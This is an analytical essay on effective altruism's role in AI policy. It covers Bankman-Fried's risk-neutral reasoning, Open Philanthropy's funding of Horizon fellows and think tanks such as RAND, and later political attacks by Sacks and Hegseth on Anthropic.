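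The FTX affair should make an outsider less willing to defer to effective altruist leaders' estimates of AI risk. That matters because nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, and many people who quote a figure are trusting someone else's. Suppose a reader's own estimate is 1%, an effective altruist leader's is 10%, and the reader gives the two equal weight, for a combined estimate of 5.5%. If the FTX affair cuts the leader's weight from a half to a quarter, the combined estimate falls to 3.25%, which is still plenty of reason to worry.

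Readers who can check an argument themselves don't have to defer to the people making it. The case for AI risk also has supporters whose reputations didn't depend on Bankman-Fried. Torres remembers that the movement once found it hard to interest Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field. Both now warn of catastrophe. Gebru, who knew Bengio well, says he wasn't part of the TESCREAL movement and suspects he adopted something like a "secular religion" after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, but Bengio may simply have found the argument convincing.

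### Double or nothing

The best evidence for the claim about shared reasoning is an interview Bankman-Fried gave in January 2022, when FTX was still thriving and he had no crime to explain away. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. Bankman-Fried said he was, and that he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about a gamble's expected value and not about how widely its results might vary.

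Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and keep playing.

Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so a risk-neutral player should accept every round. But the world survives only if the player wins every round, so the chance of survival after *n* rounds is 0.51ⁿ.

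| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if the world survives | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10²⁹ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anyone is alive is about 1 in 840. The expected value rises only because the one outcome with survivors contains 1,024 Earths.

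Bankman-Fried's first caveat was that the two Earths had to be in universes that couldn't interact. Otherwise, the people on the first might have colonised the second anyway, and the prize would be worth less than double. Cowen told him to assume that the prize was two Earths. Bankman-Fried then wondered how anyone could know that the odds were real, but he set that doubt aside himself and accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen asked whether he wouldn't gamble the world into nonexistence, he replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". Cowen also asked which implications of utilitarianism he would refuse to accept. Bankman-Fried didn't give a limit, although he admitted that infinite values broke the mathematics.

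There is a reasonable idea behind this. For most people a second million dollars is worth less than the first, which is why they turn down double-or-nothing bets on their savings. Professional gamblers turn them down too. At Cowen's odds, the Kelly criterion, a formula for growing a bankroll over many bets, gives a stake of only 2% of the bankroll. A small donor has less need to be careful. If a thousand malaria nets protect about twice as many children as five hundred, doubling the donation does about twice as much good, and other donors will still be there if the gamble fails. Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, once joked on a blog that people who refuse such bets are "lame and not EAs".

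That reasoning fails if the donor supplies a large part of a whole field's money, as Bankman-Fried did, because no one can easily replace it. It also doesn't justify gambling with what belongs to others. The player in Cowen's game bets the lives of everyone on Earth without asking them, as FTX did with its customers' deposits.

At the trial, Ellison connected the philosophy more directly to the crime. She testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no real place in utilitarianism, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most good. She was a cooperating witness, but her account fits what he had told Cowen. His use of customers' money fits it less well. He took the money to cover Alameda's losses, and many frauds by people with no philosophy have worked the same way. He also spent some of it on property. His beliefs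 most likely made it easier for him to take the risk and steal the money, but it is harder to believe that he would have been honest without them.

### "Mostly a front"

Bankman-Fried confused matters himself in a long Twitter exchange with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, a few days after the bankruptcy. When she asked whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front", he answered "Yeah", according to Futurism, and added that this was "not *all* of it" but "a lot". Molly White, who reported on the trial in her newsletter, called the exchange one of his most explosive conversations and noted that he later said he hadn't expected it to become public. Piper replied that he knew she was a journalist, and that she had emailed him from her work account to say she was writing about the exchange.

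Many readers took Bankman-Fried to mean that he had never believed in effective altruism. If so, the fraud is weak evidence about the movement's reasoning, because he was using its language as advertising. But Piper had just been asking only about his earlier statements that people shouldn't do wrong for the sake of a greater good. If he was answering that question, he had faked his respect for moral limits, but his belief in maximising good may have been sincere. This would greatly help the critics, because it would mean that he endorsed moral limits in public but acted on his calculations of the greater good.

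The second reading fits the context better and also fits the Cowen interview. But Bankman-Fried's messages to Piper are not enough to prove either reading, because he was a habitual liar in serious legal trouble. He has also continued to change his message for new audiences. Beck (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, quotes a post published from Bankman-Fried's account while he was in prison, which praised Trump's treatment of cryptocurrency companies.

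Moskovitz, the movement's largest remaining donor, tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged the unethical behaviour or supplied a "convenient rationalization" for it, and that either was bad, Fortune reported. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of an ambitious career, added a note to its podcast interview with him that said, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

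MacAskill defended the ideas more firmly, saying that Bankman-Fried had not lived by the morals of effective altruism. In a book published three months before the collapse, MacAskill had warned that "history is littered with people doing bad things while believing they were doing good".

Torres thinks a warning like that is too weak. Torres left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that had turned violent. These movements often combined a vision of a perfect future with the belief that good ends justify the means, and Torres asks "what means are off the table" if the end is utopia. An advocate can tell followers to obey ordinary morality, but if the theory assigns astronomical value to the future, a sufficiently confident follower will calculate that their own case is an exception. This is a fair objection to utilitarians who treat honesty only as a useful habit.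 It has less force against people who think stealing is wrong whatever it might pay for, and Torres accepts that the movement includes such people, saying that you don't have to be a utilitarian to be an effective altruist or even a longtermist.

### Which arguments about AI need this reasoning?

Bankman-Fried's reasoning had two faults. He let a huge possible gain outweigh near-certain ruin, and he was willing to risk what belonged to other people. Some arguments about AI share the first fault.

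The clearest example is the one Gebru heard from her acquaintance. Torres cites a longtermist estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people. Suppose that some project reduces the risk of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰, an amount far too small for anyone to detect:

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ expected lives

That is more than 100 million times the number of people now alive. On this arithmetic, almost any project that claims to reduce the risk is worth more than curing malaria, and no evidence could make the claimed effect too small to matter. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic needs to explain why they wouldn't also play Cowen's game, where a tiny chance of a vast reward keeps the average payoff rising. They could ignore probabilities below some threshold or cap how much value the future can have, but either would also remove most of the argument for such projects.

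The argument changes if the probability is substantial. At Ord's figure of one in ten, a person needs no special theory of value to be worried. Most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a one in ten chance of crashing, whether or not they cared about future generations. Someone who dislikes risk more than Bankman-Fried did would be more worried by that figure.

His rule might favour building the technology quickly. Suppose that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making the world better. A risk-neutral gambler should go ahead if the better world is worth more than about 1.11 times the present one (1 ÷ 0.9). Since enthusiasts promise an end to disease and an age of abundance, he would take the bet. The people who want to slow down are refusing it. They could be wrong about the 10%, but that would be a mistake about technology, and Bankman-Fried's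 attitude to gambling is no evidence either way. A risk-neutral longtermist might also refuse, if waiting would make the technology safer and sacrifice little of its benefit.

Arguments about misuse depend even less on Bankman-Fried's reasoning. A government that wants to stop an AI system from helping someone make a biological weapon has much the same aim as when it restricts access to dangerous pathogens.

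The critics have a stronger argument about priorities. Torres quotes Bostrom describing the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Someone who sees the world wars that way could easily overlook a few hundred traumatised data workers in Kenya, and Gebru says this has already happened. She recalls Hinton telling CNN that her concerns about language models were minuscule compared with his.

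That ranking needs longtermism only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is very low. At one in ten, a person who cares only about the present generation could reasonably put AI first, while at one in a billion only the far future could justify doing so. Even at one in ten, a government could also protect the data workers, since labour law doesn't compete with alignment research for the same money.

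## What did reporters find about Open Philanthropy's fellows and think tanks?

On 13 October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which moved the argument about money from research to lawmaking. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began in 2022. He also listed more than $110 million in Open Philanthropy grants to two think tanks that advise the government on technology.

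None of the organisations that answered the reporter denied the payments, but they objected to the conclusion that the money was steering Congress towards remote dangers and away from the harm AI was already doing. Many of the payments can be confirmed in grant records and on Horizon's website. The claim that the money was steering Congress is an inference, which the article supports mostly with quotations from critics.

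### How the fellowship works

Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made. The fellows then talk to offices that might want them, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot. He said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

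The host gets an expert it doesn't have to pay for. Congress has few staff who understand AI, and both supporters and critics told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy's network had grown largely because of that shortage.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first class of fellows, and Bordelon wrote that it had "effectively created" Horizon. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had no legal entity and had never run a non-profit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project while he ran it independently. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon might well not exist without Open Philanthropy, but Bordelon found no case of the funder directing a fellow's work.

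He named fellows in six congressional offices. Their hosts described the work as follows:

| Host | Fellow | What the host told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | Works under senior aides; the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | Has limited involvement in AI; works mainly on a biotechnology commission |
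| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI; came directly from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions; would not say whether the fellow works on licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI | Works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee has since hired the fellow |

Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, relied most on Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young for AI legislation. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

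Bordelon wrote that fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation among a fellow's likely duties, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI. This makes the claim plausible, because congressional staff routinely draft legislation, but he did not identify a clause that any fellow had written. Blumenthal's office chose not to settle the most interesting case, though it could have.

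### Who pays a borrowed official?

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow a specialist from a university or non-profit. The specialist works for the agency but can stay on the home employer's payroll, and the two organisations negotiate whether the agency reimburses all, some or none of the salary.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such loan, based on government documents. Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, used the Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Matheny had been founding director. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid for him even though Open Philanthropy financed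 almost all of CSET. Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

Horizon, a non-profit, pays for its fellows. Bordelon wrote that the Act allows this on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies, although congressional offices must also follow House and Senate ethics rules. Neither he nor his sources claimed that the fellowships were illegal.

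Other donors had already paid for government staff. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid a member of the White House science office who later became the office's chief of staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

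Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation from which their backers might gain. He also described Horizon's fellows as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description depends on treating Open Philanthropy as part of the industry because of its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Levine rejected any suggestion of a financial motive. But Stretton's rule would exclude the fellows even if nobody stood to profit, because Open Philanthropy wanted Washington to regulate catastrophic risks.

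It would also exclude many other people, such as a scientific society's fellow who works on research budgets. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional technology fellows. Their comparison is fair, but the programmes are no longer entirely separate from Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry on grants, lists both among the organisations that have since received money from Horizon.

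David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure. He thought paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy did little to hide the fellowship. Horizon published its fellows' placements and biographies, including the one that mentioned OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its website. But Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current income came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant. An organisation that claims to be independent of a donor should be able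 to say how much of its budget the donor provides.

Later accounts dropped some of the story's qualifications. Venkatasubramanian had complained to Bordelon that the network was "all kind of hidden". Four days later, Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) said that Politico had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence". *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico feature, described the fellows and their allies as "a small army" that was dominating the capital's approach to AI.

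### What Horizon looked for in 2022

Bordelon's best evidence about how the fellowship chose people was a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023 the language was gone from Horizon's page about the fellowship, and both organisations said they did not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk.

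Someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that people exaggerate it, though a person who thinks the subject is a distraction from discrimination or copyright would probably not have applied. The document shows that the funder's priorities shaped the invitation to the first class, but not that applicants had to hold particular views. Bordelon could not tell whether Horizon removed the sentence because it looked bad or because Horizon had become a separate organisation with other donors.

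Horizon still advertises to the same audience. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's main website, appears under "Global catastrophic risks". An advertisement there will attract more people who worry about AI than one in a civil rights newsletter would, even if Horizon judges every application neutrally.

The fellows do not all agree, however. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a person close to Horizon who said that they hold a wide range of views. That person may have wanted to protect the institute. The newspaper provides better evidence when it reports that some fellows have published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments and opposing heavy regulation.

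### The grants to think tanks

Open Philanthropy spent far more on institutions than on fellows. It gave CSET $55 million before the think tank launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It also made several grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 organised a public letter, signed by leading figures in AI, that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI".

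RAND is a much older institution, founded to advise the US military, and most of its income comes from government contracts. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022. Bordelon reported two gifts to RAND, in April and May 2023, and the funders' own grant pages record at least four more:

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5M | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | $10M | Biosecurity |
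| October 2023 | $10.5M | Emerging technology |
| 2024 | $2.5M | Policy training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6M | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5M | Training, a graduate school, research on China and a research fund |

These add up to $37 million, of which $26 million came in 2023. Published totals for that year are lower because each leaves out one gift. Bordelon counted $15.5 million, without the third gift, because his article appeared in the same month as that gift, which is recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). A later Senate letter gave $16 million, which matches the two gifts for AI without the one for biosecurity.

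RAND's spokesman said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its findings. CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and added that some of its researchers study harms from today's AI. CNAS said that it takes no institutional positions on policy. All three were denying that donors dictate their conclusions, but a donor doesn't need to do that if it funds people who already share its views. Open Philanthropy left all six RAND gifts to Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy (2024) explained one of them by saying it had been "impressed" with his earlier work on technology and security. It knew what he thought about AI before it gave the money. It may also have known Scharre's views when it made his grant, three years before the debate over licensing.

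Congress sometimes heard from more than one grantee at the same hearing. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a hearing on 22 June, lists Matheny and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, as witnesses, alongside a venture capitalist and the head of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Murdick testified to a Senate panel with Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

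Bordelon went further in an interview for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) than he had in print. He said that Open Philanthropy often attaches few conditions beyond the area it wants studied, and he thought the harm came from the amount of money. According to him, policy experts who doubted the focus on extinction had become reluctant to say so on the record, and think tanks "across the board" were repeating the same message. He was in a good position to hear such complaints, but readers can't check what anonymous people declined to say in public. "Across the board" is also hard to reconcile with CSET's work on present harms. Comparing what RAND published on AI before and after April 2023 would test his claim better than RAND's assurances or its critics' suspicions.

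### Alstott's licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. He attached a detailed plan for Congress to license advanced AI and "constrain the proliferation" of the most capable systems, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

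RAND confirmed the contents of the email, so it is firmer evidence than anything in the article about what the fellows did. The email shows that a researcher at an institution that had received Open Philanthropy money was privately promoting a specific law to Congress. RAND's spokesman said Alstott wanted the plan kept private "because it was not yet final". This isn't very convincing, since Alstott had already shared the plan with 40 people who help to write laws.

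Bordelon pointed out that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in the same month. About 40 congressional staff had already received a detailed proposal by 19 April, so it was probably in preparation before the money arrived. RAND said the funding had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott was a well-known effective altruist who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he had his own reasons to want licensing. The gift may have given him more time and staff to argue for it.

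The email doesn't show that his plan became the Blumenthal–Hawley proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to license advanced AI, and critics thought licensing would benefit his company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

### Did catastrophic risk crowd out other problems?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the focus on speculative harm "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and expected it to produce the wrong laws. AI systems were already discriminating against people, spreading falsehoods and weakening privacy. Venkatasubramanian compared the extinction argument to science fiction and asked how likely such events were.

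Their objection would still apply if Horizon disclosed all its funding. It depends on the claims that catastrophic risk deserves less attention than it was getting and that Congress can't attend to both catastrophic risks and other harms. RAND's spokesman said that analysts can and should study both at the same time. Venkatasubramanian replied that Congress has a very short attention span for technology, so the experts "get one shot".

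He may be right about Congress, but Bordelon did not measure how much time Congress spent on either subject. In late September 2023, civil rights and consumer groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji said a richer and better organised network outgunned her side. That is easy to believe, but a rival's larger budget is only indirect evidence that lawmakers stopped listening to her.

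Bordelon told Schreckinger that there wasn't enough evidence for some of the fears about advanced AI. That complaint was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because much of the evidence Coefficient Giving cites came later. He also said one easy explanation for the money was that technology companies wanted a "deliberate distraction" from privacy and copyright rules, but he said even critics thought most of the people involved were true believers. People who believe the danger is real are not using it as a deliberate distraction, although companies might still welcome the effect.

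### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to develop safety standards. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order.

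RAND doesn't deny that it had a part. The Washington Examiner quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week. How much RAND contributed is disputed, and a 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sets out both accounts. Politico reported that Alstott and his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. RAND's spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

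Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate panel in September. He opposed the order and wanted to discredit it, but both texts are public, so anyone can check his claim. A complete match would be good evidence that RAND and the White House wanted the same things. It would be weaker evidence that RAND persuaded the White House, because Matheny and Alstott had worked there until the year before and may have brought the shared ideas with them to RAND. The order required companies to submit reports but not to seek permission, so Alstott's licensing scheme did not become policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

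Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees expressed concern about its work on AI. According to Schreckinger, some of them feared that RAND had become a vehicle for inserting effective altruism into policy. They knew RAND from inside and had less reason to exaggerate than its rivals did. Bordelon said that it was "not necessarily uncommon" for former officials at a think tank to stay close to the government. He was more troubled by their links to an ideological movement and to the leading AI companies.

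### NIST and Britain

The order also led to a new AI Safety Institute at NIST. Three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee signed a letter to NIST's director on 14 December, according to Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) independently reported that the lawmakers asked how the institute would award and oversee research grants.

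Politico made the connection to RAND, reporting in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that NIST was planning a research partnership with it. The lawmakers criticised NIST for not announcing a competition and complained that outside groups doing AI safety research often "hide behind secrecy". According to another copy of the article, NIST told Politico that it was looking at ways to run a competition and had made no decisions. NIST did not say whether its officials had told House staff in November that they intended to work with RAND. The letter shows bipartisan concern about fair procedure but doesn't confirm that RAND had a grant.

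Bordelon also wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In September 2023, the British government's AI taskforce announced four partners. Three of them, including the Center for AI Safety and a project of the Alignment Research Center, had received money from donors in the movement. But the taskforce's £100 million was public money, its advisers included national security officials, and the government disputed that the movement had shaped its policy.

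### Horizon since 2023

The fellowship continued to grow. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in an early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed* gives 150, but the sentence it quotes from Horizon's 2025 review covers everyone whom any Horizon programme had helped into technology policy.

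Binghamton University's advertisement *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that over 90% of the fellowship's alumni moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Horizon has a reason to publicise that figure, but critics would cite it too, because it means that paying someone's salary for one or two years can affect who works in government for much longer.

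The placements do not favour Democrats. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls", meaning limits on selling advanced chips to China, and another studied such controls at the agency that enforces them. Many effective altruists favour these limits, as do national security hawks outside the movement.

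Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Blumenthal's office had declined to answer a similar question two years earlier.

Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. The magazine named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Tax filings have since partly answered the question Zwetsloot left open. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* compiles these filings and lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave 39% of that total, $11.8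 million, in 2023.

Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors who recommend where it should go, and public filings name the manager but not the donor. Moskovitz and Tuna's share of Horizon's recorded grants was 39% if none of that money came from them and they gave nothing through the smaller funders, and about 86% if all of the $14 million came from them.

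## How did the funding story become a political attack?

On 17 November 2023, five weeks after Bordelon's article about the Horizon fellows, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the critics Bordelon quoted had wanted stricter rules for AI companies, but the investors and founders who now took up the story mostly wanted fewer. They complained that effective altruists had nearly wrecked one of the most valuable start-ups in the world.

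### The OpenAI board and California's bill

Some facts supported them. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat, which Holden Karnofsky held until 2021. Of the four directors who voted Altman out, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI for everyone.

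But Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman alone. The other two votes came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and neither had any known tie to the movement. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had removed him because they had lost trust in him, and not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that investigation, and Altman was running the company again by then, having returned five days after his removal, so outsiders have to take the finding partly on trust.

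The next fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and follow a safety plan, and to be able to shut the model down. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from both Open Philanthropy and FTX. Some opponents therefore called it an effective altruist bill. Their main objections were unrelated to the sponsor's funding: they said the bill would hurt start-ups and discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to use. The bill's supporters also included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did not need Open Philanthropy's money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risk of their uses, and he did not mention effective altruism.

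### Sacks's two charges

Until 2025, the people telling this story were mostly journalists, academics and investors. Then David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, began telling it too, and his position made it something close to government policy.

He first attacked Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The Decoder traced the quarrel to SB 53, which Newsom had just signed. The law, a milder successor to SB 1047, requires AI developers to publish information about safety and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to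 support it publicly. OpenAI said only after the law had passed that it could "live with" it.

The mechanism Sacks had in mind is plausible, because a rich company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one. But SB 53 is a poor example, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes almost every start-up. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues. He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and backed the state law because Congress was slow.

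A month later, Sacks made a second, much broader charge. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes a post in which Sacks argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations and donors. Roytburg names Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz among its backers. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who maps the network of groups concerned with AI risk. She estimated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

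Sacks recast the total as "propaganda money" for a public relations campaign, although money to "study or mitigate" a risk includes the salaries of researchers who run experiments on AI models and never speak to a journalist. Including Bankman-Fried also made the network sound more current than it was, because he had been in prison since 2023 and his fund had given nothing for three years.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, but only 39% of Americans did. The two countries also differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, offered a better objection when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which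 are not the dangers these billionaires talk about. This suggests that donations did not create most of the public's fears.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Conservatives had a reason to doubt that the work was nonpartisan, because Moskovitz had pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016. The Washington Examiner mentioned the pledge in a photo caption in its report on Biden-era AI policy. The newspaper also noted that his investment in Anthropic, part of a $124 million funding round, came at about the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the Biden administration. The timing doesn't show that these events were part of a single plan, though readers could easily infer one.

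Sacks's two charges are in some tension because they assume different motives. He accuses Anthropic of spreading fear because rules would help its business, and donors with strange beliefs of spreading fear they sincerely feel. Someone could hold both views, for instance by arguing that believers founded a company and then discovered that their beliefs were profitable. But each charge needs its own evidence, and a critic who attacks "doomers" in general can switch between the two without supporting either.

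### Hegseth and "defective altruism"

By the end of February 2026, officials were invoking effective altruism in a dispute with Anthropic that had little to do with grants. Anthropic had supplied its models to the government's classified networks since June 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted access for all lawful uses. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

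On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that could cut it off from military contractors. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm the United States military into submission" while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and he called its terms of service "defective altruism". *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his text in full.

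Hegseth used "effective altruism" to supply a motive, presenting a supplier's contract terms as an ideological attempt to "seize veto power" over the armed forces. He did not mention Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz or any other donor. Anthropic's two exceptions, for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, do not depend on beliefs specific to effective altruism. Many people who have never heard of longtermism object to mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused autonomous weapons partly because it considered present AI too unreliable.

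*The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, published in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, made a more careful case for Hegseth's side, arguing that a private company should not set rules for an elected government. It also accused Anthropic of applying its principles selectively, because the company had just loosened its own safety policy under commercial pressure and had accepted investment from Qatar. Those are fair questions for a company that presents itself as more principled than its rivals. The newsletter concluded that Anthropic objected only to American military uses, but that is hard to reconcile with the company's twenty months of work on classified networks.

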